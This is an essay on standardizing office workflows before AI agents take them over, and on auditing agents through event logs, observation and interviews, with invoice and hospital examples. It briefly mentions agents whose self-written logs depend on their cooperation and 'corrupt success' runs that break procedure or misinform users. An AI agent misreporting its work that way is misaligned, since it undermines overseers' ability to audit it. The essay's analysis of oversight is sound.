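# Standardizing workflows for AI agents, and what it does to auditing them

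## What is standardized before an agent is deployed, and what an audit needs to know

An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model and carries out a task in several steps, calling software tools and changing records. Companies and public bodies now give agents office work that clerks used to do, such as answering customers, managing bookings and paying bills. Many of these organizations standardize the work first. A workflow is the sequence of steps, decisions and handovers used to complete a piece of work. Standardizing it means fixing its steps, rules and data formats so that every case is handled and recorded in the same way. The result is a written procedure, a document or piece of code that sets out how to do the work. Many offices call it a standard operating procedure.

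A company might pay supplier invoices in five steps. A clerk receives the invoice, matches it to a purchase order, checks the account number against the supplier's bank details on file, gets a manager's approval and pays. One experienced clerk also phones the supplier whenever an email asks the company to use new bank details, to find out whether the request is genuine. No document contains that step. The company now wants an agent to do the job, so somebody has to specify what the job is.

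### Fixing the work in advance

*Map Out Your Workflows*, by the Columbia University computer scientist Lydia Chilton, gives typical advice. In most workplaces, knowledge of how work gets done is in email threads, chat messages and informal agreements, where an agent can do little with it. So an organization should first define its tasks, the information they need and what counts as success. Then it should write down the rules, specify inputs and outputs, digitize the steps and build interfaces through which programs can exchange data. Chilton would redesign any process in which somebody still copies information by hand.

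The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) sets a stricter test in *AGENTSUS03-BP02 Build agents to mirror your organizational skills and competencies*. A process suits an agent when the organization understands it well, has documented its steps and made its decision criteria explicit, and has several experts who carry it out the same way. Before anyone approves development, the experts supply the decision logic, the handling of exceptions and the criteria for success. The agent then follows the same decision trees, checkpoints and escalation paths as the experts, where escalation means handing a case to a person because the procedure does not settle it. AWS offers no measurements to support this advice. It says the main danger is that the agent will copy whichever variant of the process the documents capture and, if that variant is wrong, repeat the error in every run.

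For invoices, the team would specify how much an invoice may differ from its purchase order, the format of account numbers, the amount above which a senior manager must approve, and what happens when there is no purchase order. The team would include the phone call only if the clerk thought to mention it.

Some practitioners doubt that the documents can come first. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a project for small tourism firms, where office staff drew up a daily planning sheet by reading booking emails, reconciling changes, checking which activities and vehicles were free and allocating customers to them. One engineer, using AI coding tools and in constant contact with the business, divided this work among separate agents that read the email, filtered the bookings, looked up activities and transport, wrote the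 sheet and published it for a person to review. In the team's experience, nobody could fully specify the requirements at the start, and exceptions and unspoken assumptions emerged as staff discussed early versions of the agents. This is one team's account of its own work, but it fits the invoice case, where a clerk who forgets to mention the phone call in an interview may well object when an agent accepts new bank details without one.

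### Robots, agents and logs

Software robots were doing this kind of work before agents. They are scripts that repeat fixed steps on a computer's screens and forms, an approach the industry calls robotic process automation (RPA). *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) gives the example of a bot that takes an invoice from an email, extracts the data and enters it in another system. Such automation suits repetitive tasks for which designers can foresee every scenario. When no rule covers a case, an automated system may stop or wait for a person.

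The same paper describes an AI agent as able to take in information from several sources, weigh options and carry out the one it chooses. If an invoice lacks an order number, a robot halts, whereas an agent might search the mailbox, infer which order the supplier meant and carry on. This is useful, but it removes the stoppage that would have alerted somebody to a gap in the rules. The difference is one of degree, since many agents in practice run on short, fixed workflows.

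Both kinds of software leave records. An event log is a table of time-stamped actions, each tied to one case and one activity. For one invoice it might look like this:

| Case | Activity | Time | Performed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1042 | Receive invoice | 3 March, 09:12 | Clerk |
| 1042 | Match to purchase order | 3 March, 09:20 | Clerk |
| 1042 | Check bank details | 3 March, 09:24 | Clerk |
| 1042 | Approve | 4 March, 14:05 | Manager |
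| 1042 | Pay | 5 March, 08:00 | Clerk |

These five rows form a trace, the ordered events of a single case or of a single agent run. An agent writes its own log, which is a weakness the invoice system's log doesn't have. *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a tool for observing agents from outside, notes that such a log contains what the agent reports about itself and does not show what the programs the agent started did. The log's value as evidence therefore depends on the agent's cooperation.

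Process mining is a family of methods for reconstructing and checking workflows from event logs. Process discovery uses the log to build a model of how the work ran, including unexpected exceptions. Conformance checking compares the log with a model of the written procedure and lists the differences. Dumas and colleagues also describe variant analysis, which compares how different groups, such as two regional offices, perform the same process. All of these methods rely on the log, so they cannot examine work that was never logged.

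### Monitoring, audit and the three questions

In monitoring, the people who operate the agent watch its runs continuously. In an audit, someone independent of the operators periodically examines whether the work and its controls are sound. A control is a step meant to prevent or catch errors, such as the manager's approval. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) draws a similar line in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). Ongoing monitoring is part of daily operations, while separate evaluations are periodic and can also test whether the monitoring works. GAO notes that reviewers who are not responsible for the activity are more objective.

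In its glossary entry for *audit*, the US standards institute NIST says that an auditor checks compliance with procedures and assesses whether the controls are adequate. Neither task covers the outcome of a particular case. With that included, an audit of an agent must establish whether the agent followed the steps, whether the result was right, and whether the procedure itself was sound.

Financial auditors have long distinguished between whether a control is followed, whether it is well designed, and whether the accounts are correct. *AS 2201*, a standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) for auditors of US listed companies, separates the first two. A control has operating effectiveness if it runs as designed and the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence. It has design effectiveness if it would prevent or detect material errors and fraud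 when such people operate it as prescribed. Auditors check whether the accounts are correct in the audit of the financial statements, which they carry out together with the audit of controls. The PCAOB also warns that controls may have a material weakness even when the accounts contain no material misstatement. By the same reasoning, a year of correct payments would not prove that an agent's payment procedure is sound.

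The three answers can differ for a single invoice. If the agent skips the match with the purchase order and pays an invoice that happens to be genuine, the run is a corrupt success, meaning that it reaches the right result while breaking the procedure or misinforming the user. A compliant failure is a run that follows every written step and still produces a bad result. For example, a fraudster emails new bank details, which are put on file without a phone call to confirm them. The account number on the fraudster's invoice then matches the one on file, so the manager approves the invoice and the company pays the fraudster. An audit that checked only the steps would miss this fraud, though it would flag the payment of the genuine invoice.

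To judge the procedure itself, the auditor needs knowledge from outside it. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow a range of criteria, from the law to the organization's own policies and processes. If the company's invoice procedure is the only criterion, the auditor cannot record a missing phone call as a finding. The certification body Quality Austria (2026) interprets the new edition as saying that an audit should establish not only conformity but also whether the system is suitable and effective in the organization's actual environment.

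One established way to find out is the walkthrough that PCAOB describes. The auditor follows a transaction from its origin to the company's books, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and asks them at each important point what they think the procedure requires. These probing questions expose places where a necessary control is missing. An auditor who asked the clerk what happens when a supplier changes banks would hear about the phone call. Once an agent replaces the clerk, nobody at that point in the process can answer the question.

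### Four kinds of unwritten work

Unwritten work is whatever people do to get the job done that isn't in the written procedure. Bandara and colleagues say that documents rarely capture informal rules, exceptions and judgment built up over years. They warn that agents built without these behave correctly in ideal scenarios but break down in real conditions. Unwritten work is too broad a category for an auditor, because different parts of it stay out of sight for different reasons.

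People know some of it well but have never written it down. The clerk, for example, could state the rule about phoning suppliers in a sentence. *PRAXIS* (2026), a study of coding agents, found the same in software projects, where programs depend on undocumented agreements between components and on unstated business rules. In one case, nothing the agent could observe suggested that anything was missing, so it confidently submitted well-formed code that failed every test. *PRAXIS* calls such knowledge tacit, though a developer who knew the agreement could probably have explained it.

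Tacit knowledge in the stricter sense, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, rests on skill or judgment that its holder cannot fully put into words. The clerk may feel that something is wrong with an email from a familiar supplier but be unable to say what. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which proposes packaging a company's knowledge into "skills" for agents, cites an older argument by Brown and Duguid that this kind of judgment is social, and that systems built around documents undervalue the practice in which people use information. Recording more would capture only part of this knowledge. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes a network through which AI assistants share what they learn from their users, but it claims to capture only "residues" of tacit knowledge, the traces that surface as somebody works with the assistant.

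People also conceal workarounds, which are deliberate departures from the written procedure to get past an obstacle, and they may have good reason to. Goedecke, in *Seeing like a software company*, describes engineers who need a one-line change from another team and ask a friend there directly, because the official route takes weeks or months. In Goedecke's account, the company depends on such favors but punishes engineers who announce them, even when the managers wanted the work done. This is one engineer's view of large software firms, not the result of a survey, but the incentive is easy to recognize elsewhere. In the invoice office, a manager who travels a lot might lend the clerk a password so that urgent bills go out on time. The event log would then show an approval the manager never gave, and a false record is worse than an incomplete one.

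Finally, some work happens outside any system that keeps a log, such as on the phone, in a corridor or on a slip of paper. The clerk's call is an example, and it is also one of the things that nobody wrote down. Adding the call to the procedure makes the rule known, but the call still leaves no record until the invoice system has a field for who phoned whom and when. The PCAOB accepts that some controls produce no documents. In less formal organizations, an auditor may combine questions to staff with observation, or perform the control again, but questions alone are never enough to conclude that the control works.

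### Legibility and the two claims

In the political scientist James C. Scott's term, an organization makes people, land and activity "legible" when it arranges them so that an outsider can identify and count them without a local guide. His example in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, is a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several nearby towns have a Durham Road of their own. These names work well for residents, but an ambulance dispatcher needs "Route 77". Scott also gave a warning from German forestry, where officials who wanted timber they could count planted single species in straight rows. Yields were steady for nearly a century, but then growth fell steeply because the old undergrowth and mixture of species had kept the soil fertile. He thought the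 lesson applied to large firms as much as to states.

An auditor comes from outside and needs a standard to check the work against, which fixed steps provide. If five clerks pay invoices in five ways, nobody can say whether a sixth way is a fault. With one procedure and one log format, conformance checking can cover every invoice of the year, and AWS expects its tools to show where an agent has drifted from documented practice. The PCAOB treats an automated control as generally lower in risk than one that relies on an individual, provided that the general controls over the computer systems work. A language model is less predictable than conventional software, so this applies best to the parts of an agent's workflow that ordinary code enforces. Uniformity has some value even when the procedure is wrong, because if an agent makes the same mistake in every case of a certain type, finding one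 makes it easy to find the others.

The opposing claim is that the record of a standardized workflow shows only the steps the procedure names. The people who design the log provide for the steps they know about, and the model used in conformance checking comes from the same understanding of the work, so a step missing from both produces no mismatch. The clerk's trace and the agent's show the same five activities in the same order, although the clerk phoned the supplier and the agent did not. Escalation doesn't catch the omission, because the agent hands over cases that the procedure leaves open, and this one looks settled. Standardizing can also remove clues that a step is missing. An organization that wants to pass the AWS test has a reason to smooth over differences between its experts, including one clerk's unusual habit of phoning suppliers, which would have made an auditor curious.

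Defenders of standardization can reasonably reply that the phone call should be written into the procedure and given a field in the log. An auditor could then check it for every change of bank details, which nobody could do when it was one clerk's habit. This reply is weaker for tacit skill, which written rules can't fully capture, and weaker still for workarounds, which their users don't want written down. The two claims also concern different faults, namely departures from the procedure and gaps in it. The dispute is over how much important work stays outside the procedure after an honest effort to write it down, and whether anyone looks for that work.

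## Finding out how the work is really done

Most organizations can start looking for unwritten work in their own records, which an analyst can read without disturbing anybody. The analyst extracts an event log, builds a process model from it and compares that model with the official one. The analyst then visits the office to watch people work and ask about whatever the log doesn't explain.

### Building an event log

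Few systems hold a ready-made event log. Van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the SWORD to the Test*, searched for workarounds in the records of a Dutch university hospital, whose information system had 386 tables. They needed a data manager to find the tables that recorded what staff did for each patient, and they spent most of the study extracting and preparing data. Lohr, Bartelheimer and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the LongSWORD*, adapted the method with two industrial firms and added the missing steps for preparing a log.

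An invoice office has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice together with an email announcing new bank details. The analyst assembles the trace from five places:

| Case | Activity | Time | Source of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1057 | Receive invoice | 10 March, 10:05 | Invoice mailbox |
| 1057 | Match to purchase order | 10 March, 10:11 | Purchasing system |
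| 1057 | Check bank details | 10 March, 11:02 | Supplier file |
| 1057 | Approve | 11 March, 13:30 | Approval system |
| 1057 | Pay | 12 March, 08:00 | Bank payment file |

Between 10:11 and 11:02 the clerk phoned the supplier, waited for a call back and confirmed the new account number. No system recorded the call, so the log shows only a 51-minute gap between two steps that were four minutes apart for invoice 1042.

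The analyst also has to choose what counts as a case. The change of bank details belongs to the supplier's record, so it may be missing from the trace if each invoice is a case. Treating each supplier as a case puts the change and the payments after it in one trace, where an auditor can see how soon money went to the new account. In *The SWORD is Mightier than the Interview*, Van der Waal, Beerepoot and colleagues (2022) suggest treating each employee as a case to study individual habits. When the software supplies no case number, they suggest grouping events that are close together in time or splitting the log at each login and logout.

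Activity names need similar care. If the supplier file records "Update record" for both a new postal address and a new bank account, nobody can search the log for bank account changes. Times can be ambiguous too, since staff may enter an action hours after doing it. *SWORD Extractor* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and Reijers, 2024), a tool for analysts who do not program, therefore has separate columns for when an activity started, when it ended and when somebody logged it, as well as columns for the case, the activity and the person. Only the case column is compulsory, but each missing column rules out some searches.

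### Discovering a model and comparing it with the official one

The simplest way to discover a process model is to count how often one activity directly follows another and draw the counts as arrows in a diagram. If "Check bank details" comes straight after "Match to purchase order" in 940 of 1,000 invoices, and "Approve" does in the other 60, the diagram has two arrows leading out of the matching step, labelled 940 and 60. The analyst can then ask why 60 invoices skipped the check. More elaborate algorithms also work out which steps are alternatives and which can run in parallel.

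If an analyst draws every arrow, the diagram soon becomes too tangled to read, but dropping the rare arrows removes the exceptions, which are often what an auditor wants to see. In *A User Evaluation of Automated Process Discovery Algorithms*, Maggi, Marrella and colleagues (2018) had domain experts judge several algorithms on a real log from an international software company, and concluded that the field had not explored some of its trade-offs.

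An analyst can compare the actual process with the official one only if an official one exists. *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* (Wijnhoven et al., 2023) studied a medium-sized company and treated each difference between the two as a possible workaround. Firms of this size often have no official design, and the data in their software can be ambiguous, so the analyst has to settle both matters before comparing anything. The study found that an incomplete official model hindered the search for workarounds and that people had to interpret the output. In the invoice office, for example, if the official model omits credit notes, every credit note looks like a deviation. If the firm filled such gaps by adopting the discovered model as its official one, it would be comparing the log with itself and would find very little.

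A complete handbook can also mislead. *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds* (Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues, 2021) examines a Dutch hospital where nurses were supposed to screen patients for malnutrition after admission. Some staff did it earlier to save time on the ward. One patient arrived at 15:39, was screened at 15:48 and was formally admitted at 18:24. A check that looked for a screening after each admission would count this patient as unscreened, so the hospital's figures would understate how many patients it screened.

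### Searching the log for workarounds

The SWORD method (for "semi-automated workaround detection") needs no official model, because it looks for cases that differ from the others. It uses 22 patterns: eight concern which activities occur and in what order, three concern data values, five concern who did the work, and six concern time. Nine of the patterns are useful only to someone who already knows which workaround to look for. The other 13 can reveal new ones, such as an activity that somebody repeats immediately, an unusual number of people working on one case, or a long delay between doing something and logging it.

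For most of these patterns, the software calculates a Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations a case is above or below the average. In an example from the emergency department, patients waited an average of 36 minutes to see a doctor, with a standard deviation of 101 minutes. In the most extreme cases, the logged wait was about 71 hours, or about 42 standard deviations above the average. The analyst ranks the cases by score and shows the highest-ranked ones to an expert, because a log rarely contains the intention that separates a workaround from a mistake or fraud.

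Van der Waal and colleagues tried this on one week of data from two departments. The emergency department's log had 341 visits and 7,764 events, and the log from a nursing ward for stroke and similar conditions had 31 stays and 2,148 events. The data were good enough to check nine of the 13 patterns. For each pattern, one doctor per department looked at a summary of the highest-ranked cases and at the most extreme case in full. The doctors recognized 11 types of workaround, seven in the emergency department and four on the ward.

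Some of the explanations would have been hard to guess. Staff found it difficult to register new patients at weekends except through the emergency department, so they registered patients there who actually went straight to a ward and never saw an emergency nurse. Other patients seemed to have stayed for three days because the software would not discharge anyone until a nurse had entered certain checks, including a pain score for people who had come in with breathing trouble. On busy days, nurses sent patients home before entering the checks and listed them under "somewhere else" until there was time to fill in the form.

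The trials show how many patterns led to real workarounds, but not how many of the flagged cases were real, because the doctors mostly judged summaries. In the emergency department, all nine patterns led to at least one workaround that the doctor confirmed. On the ward, at most four of the nine did, and in the group's smaller 2022 trial, two of three did. For individual cases, van der Waal and colleagues say only that many of the top-ranked ones pointed to real workarounds. A follow-up, *Whetting the SWORD* (2024), comes closer to a figure for cases. A statistical model trained on 10 to 15 expert-labelled cases reached an F1 score of about 0.75. This score combines the share of flagged cases that are genuine workarounds with the share of genuine workarounds that the model flags, and it would be 0.75 if both were three quarters.

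The number of workarounds that went unnoticed is unknown. Both experts were doctors, who found it harder to judge work that only other staff had done, and the researchers expect that nurses would have recognized more. The 2022 paper also notes that a workaround can become more common than the official procedure. The workaround then sets the average, so the scoring can miss it. If nearly every clerk in an office lends out a password, the clerk who refuses is the outlier. The method would also miss a counterpart to the invoice clerk's call that the researchers mention. Nurses sometimes phoned the pharmacy to ask whether a prescription had arrived instead of looking it up, and neither the call nor the check left a record.

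Hospitals are unusual in their strict hierarchies and complicated work, so these results may not apply to an invoice office. Evidence from more similar settings is limited, but Van der Waal and colleagues report that a study of a university finance process found two types of workaround using the same patterns, without prior knowledge of the process, and that the findings were used to improve it.

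Beerepoot and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with 51 workarounds that researchers had seen or heard about in five Dutch healthcare organizations. They looked for eight of them in the logs of a sixth and found all eight, but each needed its own rule. For example, nurses were supposed to enter vital signs immediately, so a reading taken at 08:00 and entered at 11:04 indicated that a nurse had noted the numbers on paper first. Nurses could also place one-time orders for medicine in emergencies, but they did so when a doctor was busy or at home too. A single order looks the same in both situations, so the team could only compare wards and flag those where one-time orders made up an unusually large share. Finding all eight means less than it seems to, because the hospital's own staff had picked workarounds that looked feasible to find in data. The study does show that an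 analyst who has heard about a workaround can often measure it afterwards.

### When the log is complete but false

Hospitals that use barcode scanning for medicines put a barcode on each patient's wristband and on each package. The nurse scans both at the bedside, and the software compares them with the prescription, warns of any mismatch, and makes a time-stamped record of every dose. These records should make the process easy to analyze from logs. Lichtner and Dowding note in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* that the checks can prevent an error only if the nurse finishes them before giving the medicine, for one patient at a time.

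*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) documented 15 types of workaround in American hospitals and traced them to 31 causes. The researchers used observation, interviews and the log of overrides, and took part in one hospital's own review of how the process could fail, according to a US government agency's digest, AHRQ PSNet's *Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems* (2011). The causes included unreadable barcodes, medicines with no barcode, failing batteries and patchy wireless coverage. Scanning also fit poorly with the work. Nurses fixed patients' barcodes to computer carts and supply cabinets because scanning those was faster than scanning wristbands, according to Today's Hospitalist's *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety*.

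When a nurse scans a patient's barcode on a cart rather than the one on the wristband, nobody checks at the bedside who the patient is. The scan still produces the same row in the log as a wristband scan, with the right patient, the right medicine, a plausible time and the nurse's name. Conformance checking would pass it because the log is complete and every step is in order. If the nurse had overridden the scanner instead, an auditor could at least count the overrides.

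Workarounds produce other false entries. For *I know I shouldn't but …*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) spent 91 whole or partial shifts on six wards in two Australian hospitals. They saw nurses sign for medicines before giving them. Some medicines require a second nurse to witness the dose at the bedside, and the second nurse sometimes signed while the first was still preparing it. Nurses also marked late medicines as "delayed" to clear an overdue alert, which was meant to keep medicines on time. At one hospital the alert appeared beside the patient's name, where colleagues could easily see whose patient it was, and nurses there wanted it gone because they took it as a sign of personal failure.

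An entry can be false even when everyone follows the rules. In *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2017) compared the instructions of four Dutch hospitals. If a patient was asleep or away, one hospital instructed the nurse to leave the medicine by the bed, register it as given and check at two in the morning. The label can also be wrong. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory cites a review of 128 labelling errors reported in the summer of 2006, 65 of which came from attaching one product's barcode to another. The scanner then accepts the wrong medicine as the right one. An AI agent that used such records to decide whether a patient was due another dose could not tell these entries from true ones.

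### How common it is

The 2017 paper was the plan for a large observational study in those four hospitals. Between 2014 and 2016, three trained pharmacy students accompanied nurses on their medication rounds, wrote down what each nurse did and afterwards compared their notes with the ward's written procedures. They told the nurses they were monitoring how the medication system performed, so that the nurses would not change their behavior. The nurses knew the students were watching, but not exactly what they were recording.

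*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) covers 5,793 administrations by 272 nurses to 1,230 patients. Student observers saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of them, or 62.7%. The researchers had assumed 8% when they calculated how many observations they needed. About 36% of the workarounds were departures from the basic procedure, such as not scanning at all, and 28% concerned the patient's barcode, often because the patient had no wristband. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high where a nurse had six or more patients as on better-staffed wards, and 3.6 times as high in the evening round as in the morning.

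In an earlier analysis of the same observations, the team found that medication errors were associated with workarounds, but this does not prove that the workarounds caused the errors. Overworked nurses might be prone to both, and the team had not planned to adjust for the number of patients per nurse. The plan also counted departures from hospital policy as errors, which overlaps with its definition of a workaround. Some workarounds may protect patients. Debono and colleagues describe nurses who left the computer cart outside the rooms of infectious patients to avoid spreading bacteria, although they knew this made a mix-up of medicines more likely.

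### Comparing logs, observation and interviews

Log analysis takes little time from the people who do the work. Van der Waal and colleagues needed one 90-minute interview with each expert, while earlier studies based on interviews and observation had taken 20 to 30 hours of staff time. Their figure excludes the analysts' own work on the data. Log analysis also reveals less, because logs seldom record why people act as they do. At the hospital Beerepoot and colleagues studied, nurses explained that they entered vital signs late because there were too few portable computers around nine in the morning. A manager who saw only the log might have concluded that the nurses needed training.

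Interviews supply such reasons, but only for things people notice and will admit. Some nurses in Debono and colleagues' study denied using workarounds that the researchers had routinely seen on the wards. Others lowered their voices or called the practices "naughty". Nurses who are used to solving problems on their own may not think of a fix as a workaround. *Making the invisible visible*, a textbook chapter on finding workarounds, also describes a selection problem: studies usually interview only a few employees, and the organization chooses them.

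Observation reveals habits that staff deny or no longer notice, but it takes up an observer's whole shift. Staff may also follow the rules more closely while someone is watching. If the Dutch nurses did so despite the students' cover story, the true share of workarounds was higher than 62.7%. Logs don't require anyone to be watched, which is why analysts often recommend them, but the overdue alert shows that staff may still write an entry with managers in mind when they know managers can see it.

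| Method | Main cost | What it misses | How people behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log analysis | Extracting and preparing data | Unlogged work, false entries, reasons, and workarounds common enough to look normal | Staff may adjust entries that managers can see |
| Observation | An observer's time, often for whole shifts | Rare cases, unvisited shifts, and judgments the worker doesn't voice | Staff may follow the rules more closely than usual |
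| Interviews | Half an hour to an hour and a half per person | Habits people no longer notice and practices they won't admit | Staff may describe the official procedure |

The methods work best when the analyst uses the results of each to focus the next. In the invoice office, the analyst could list the invoices with long gaps before "Check bank details", notice that most of them involve a recent change of account, and sit beside the clerk when the next such invoice arrives. Asking about that invoice will probably get a better answer than asking about exceptions in general. Whoever writes the procedure then decides how to turn the answer into a rule.

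### When to stop looking

Researchers who rely on interviews and observation commonly stop once further sessions bring up nothing new, but this can miss rare steps. If an observer watches 60 randomly chosen invoices and sees no new unwritten step, any step that occurs in at least 5% of invoices would have had at least a 95% chance of appearing. But if the clerk makes a phone call only when an invoice has new bank details, and one invoice in 200 does, there is a 74% chance that the observer never sees the call. Observing unusual cases is quicker than watching more ordinary invoices. The observer can list the kinds that occur, such as new suppliers, changed accounts, disputed amounts and missing orders, then watch several of each or have a clerk work through old ones.

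The choice of days also matters. The Dutch figures varied so much with staffing and time of day that a week of quiet mornings would have produced a reassuring but wrong result. To avoid this problem, Debono and colleagues covered every shift and every day of the week. An invoice office would want to include the end of the financial year and the weeks when the experienced clerk is on leave.

Observers can reasonably stop once each kind of unusual case has come up more than once, someone who does the work has explained the odd patterns in the log, and the latest visits have revealed no new step that would change whether or whom the company pays. If the only remaining surprises are about the order in which clerks open windows on their screens, more watching adds little. An office about to hand the work to an agent also has a deadline, because it has to interview and watch the clerks before they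 move to other jobs.

The result will eventually go out of date. *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues, 2024) followed ten workarounds in healthcare over time. Some remained stable, while others changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously, and the researchers used historical documents to identify incidents that had influenced them. Workers seemed to adopt a workaround because they needed it themselves, rather than by copying the colleague who discovered it. So a new software release, a staff shortage or a change of policy is a good reason to look again, even where the last search found nothing.

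## Writing a procedure that an agent can follow

After watching the clerks, the office has to write what it learned into instructions. Instructions that work for people are usually incomplete for an agent because they leave out what any colleague would know. For example, an agent that isn't told who approves expenses may guess, where a new clerk would ask someone.

### The $250 rule

*Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IBM Japan, uses the example of a rule that expenses above $250 need a manager's approval. Read literally, the rule exempts an expense of exactly $250, but whoever wrote it may never have considered that case. The rule also doesn't specify how to find the manager or which program to use for the request.

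The paper includes a longer sample procedure that covers purchases under $250 and excludes those over $250, so a purchase of exactly $250 is neither covered nor excluded. Employees must ask the manager of the purchasing department. When an agent rewrote this procedure as instructions for itself, it wrote that the employee should name their "direct approver". A developer then added a step that looks up the manager's email address in the personnel system. Either version might send the request to the employee's own manager instead of the purchasing manager. An auditor would want to know about that change, and about any process that lets employees name who approves their spending.

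The developer's corrections are also easy to lose. Suppose the company raises the limit to $300 and has the agent regenerate its instructions from the new document. The corrections existed only in the old instructions, so somebody has to make them again. Nakayama and colleagues call this "SOP-skill drift". An SOP is a standard operating procedure, and a skill is the package of instructions and code that the agent runs.

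Their remedy is to keep two documents. The procedure holds the business rules, and a second document, which they call contextual knowledge, holds technical details such as program addresses and time limits. An agent first generates a skill from the procedure alone. A language model checks the skill for gaps, such as missing inputs, unclear branches and unhandled errors, and a developer edits it to fill them. The system then compares the skill before and after editing to extract what the developer added. It puts the status of $250, exceptions and company policies into the procedure, and technical details into the second document. Finally, the system generates the skill again from the two documents, without human help. If the method works, the new skill should be equivalent to the developer's.

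In a first test with three workflows and three attempts at each, eight of the nine new skills were equivalent. Results were weaker in a larger test with eight workflows and 24 attempts. A language model acting as judge accepted 12% of the skills with a plain prompt, 29% when it also had the contextual knowledge, and 58% when it also had a helper report with labels from an earlier step. Most of the improvement therefore came from the helper report. The researchers also revised the procedures in three ways and found that the contextual knowledge they had already collected covered 79.5% of the new gaps. That would spare developers much repeated work, but someone would still have to notice the remaining gaps.

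None of this tests whether the added knowledge is correct. For the expense workflow, the additions included four levels of backup approver and a rule that treats claims as duplicates if their text is 80% similar and their amounts are within 5% of each other. A language model had written the original expense procedure, so these numbers did not come from any real office's practice. If a company used the method without consulting its clerks, a developer's guess could become policy, and an auditor who checked the agent against that policy would find nothing wrong.

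### Whether all of it can be written down

Nakayama and colleagues describe the missing details as partly tacit knowledge, although most of their examples are easy to write down once somebody asks. Writers use the term both for knowledge that people have not yet written down and for knowledge that they cannot write down at all. An organization can collect the first kind through more interviews. Any work that depends on the second kind will always need a person, or at least a method other than written rules.

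The strong claim comes from *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), which begins with skills such as cycling. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how, and may even be wrong about how they do it. *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* (Tsoukas, 2002) repeats Polanyi's rule that, for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of each turn a cyclist makes is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. At twice the speed, a quarter of the curvature is enough to correct the same lean. Although the rule is accurate, nobody learns to ride by following it.

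Polanyi's explanation is that skilled people rely on many small cues while attending to something else, and that they perform worse if they focus on the cues. A teacher can describe parts of the skill, but pupils have to discover for themselves how the parts fit together. His examples include recognizing a face, which people do at a glance though any description they could give would fit millions of other faces. The invoice clerk's unease about an odd email may be knowledge of this kind.

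Much management writing treats tacit knowledge as waiting to be made explicit. Tsoukas traces this view to Nonaka and Takeuchi and considers it a misreading of Polanyi. Still, Polanyi's claim is about what skilled people can tell, and he accepts that an outside observer can identify some of the cues they use. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, cite recent work in which language models extracted useful tacit knowledge from experts' behavior. An agent might therefore learn from examples to spot odd emails, without a written rule. The auditor would then have no rule to check the agent against and could only test how well it performed.

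The weak claim fits the experience that Garg (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes in *Encoding Team Standards*. A senior engineer may reject code almost instantly, without a checklist, yet be able to explain why when asked. Garg recommends interviewing such people and turning their answers into instructions for AI coding tools. On one project, the interviews revealed that two senior engineers had different thresholds for calling a security problem critical. Nobody had noticed because the two reviewed different changes. A less experienced colleague's first review with the new instructions caught a missing authorization check. This is one consultant's account, but it shows that people can sometimes put their quick, habitual judgments into words.

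In *Plans and Situated Actions*, a thesis from Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985) raised a different difficulty. She studied people using a photocopier with a computerized help system, whose design assumed that people act by carrying out plans. She argues that a plan is one of several resources people draw on, and that it does not determine what they do. A plan has to be vague beforehand, because nobody can foresee the circumstances. Afterwards, people describe their actions as if they had followed the plan, and leave out the improvising. That helps explain why staff may describe the official procedure in interviews.

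Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can omit detail because the traveler can also look at the terrain. An agent can look only where its tools allow. It can open the supplier file, but without phone access it cannot hear that the supplier is surprised to be asked to confirm new bank details.

Adding detail to a procedure never makes it quite complete. Suchman describes an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to write down a simple conversation and, beside it, what the speakers had understood by it. The task grew as Garfinkel demanded more precision, because each explanation needed its own explanation, and the students gave up. By this argument, nobody can list everything a procedure takes for granted, although people can usually write down a particular item once a problem draws their attention to it. Suchman's work thus supports the strong claim for a procedure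 as a whole and the weak claim for many of its parts.

Suchman (1983) had already made a related complaint in writing about an accounting office, a setting close to the invoice example: designers of office systems recognized that procedures were central but tended to ignore the work of carrying them out. *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* (Brown and Duguid, 1991) draws on field studies to argue that people's actual work usually differs fundamentally from how manuals, training programs and job descriptions present it. This finding supports the weak claim because it shows that organizations had described the work badly, but it leaves open whether they could have described it well.

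The evidence from copier repair is mixed. *Talking about Machines* (Orr, 1996), a study of Xerox technicians, describes their work as continuous, highly skilled improvisation, which favors the strong claim. But according to an account published by Books in Progress, the technicians solved their most baffling problems through discussion and learned most from "war stories" about earlier repairs. A company could record these stories, since they are already in words, but it would be harder to record how a technician knows which story fits a given machine.

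Li and Zhao summarize Feldman and Pentland (2003), who distinguish the abstract description of a routine from the specific times people perform it, and warn against mistaking the description for the work. This distinction would apply to even the best description, so it is a reason to be cautious about procedures but does not help decide between the two claims.

### Four gaps in a written rule

People can write down the clerk's phone call, but the instruction "phone the supplier" would leave several questions unanswered for an agent. Li and Zhao argue that organizations give AI systems the procedure, while their staff also rely on its exceptions, on judgment and on the memory of past failures. They divide what is missing into four gaps.

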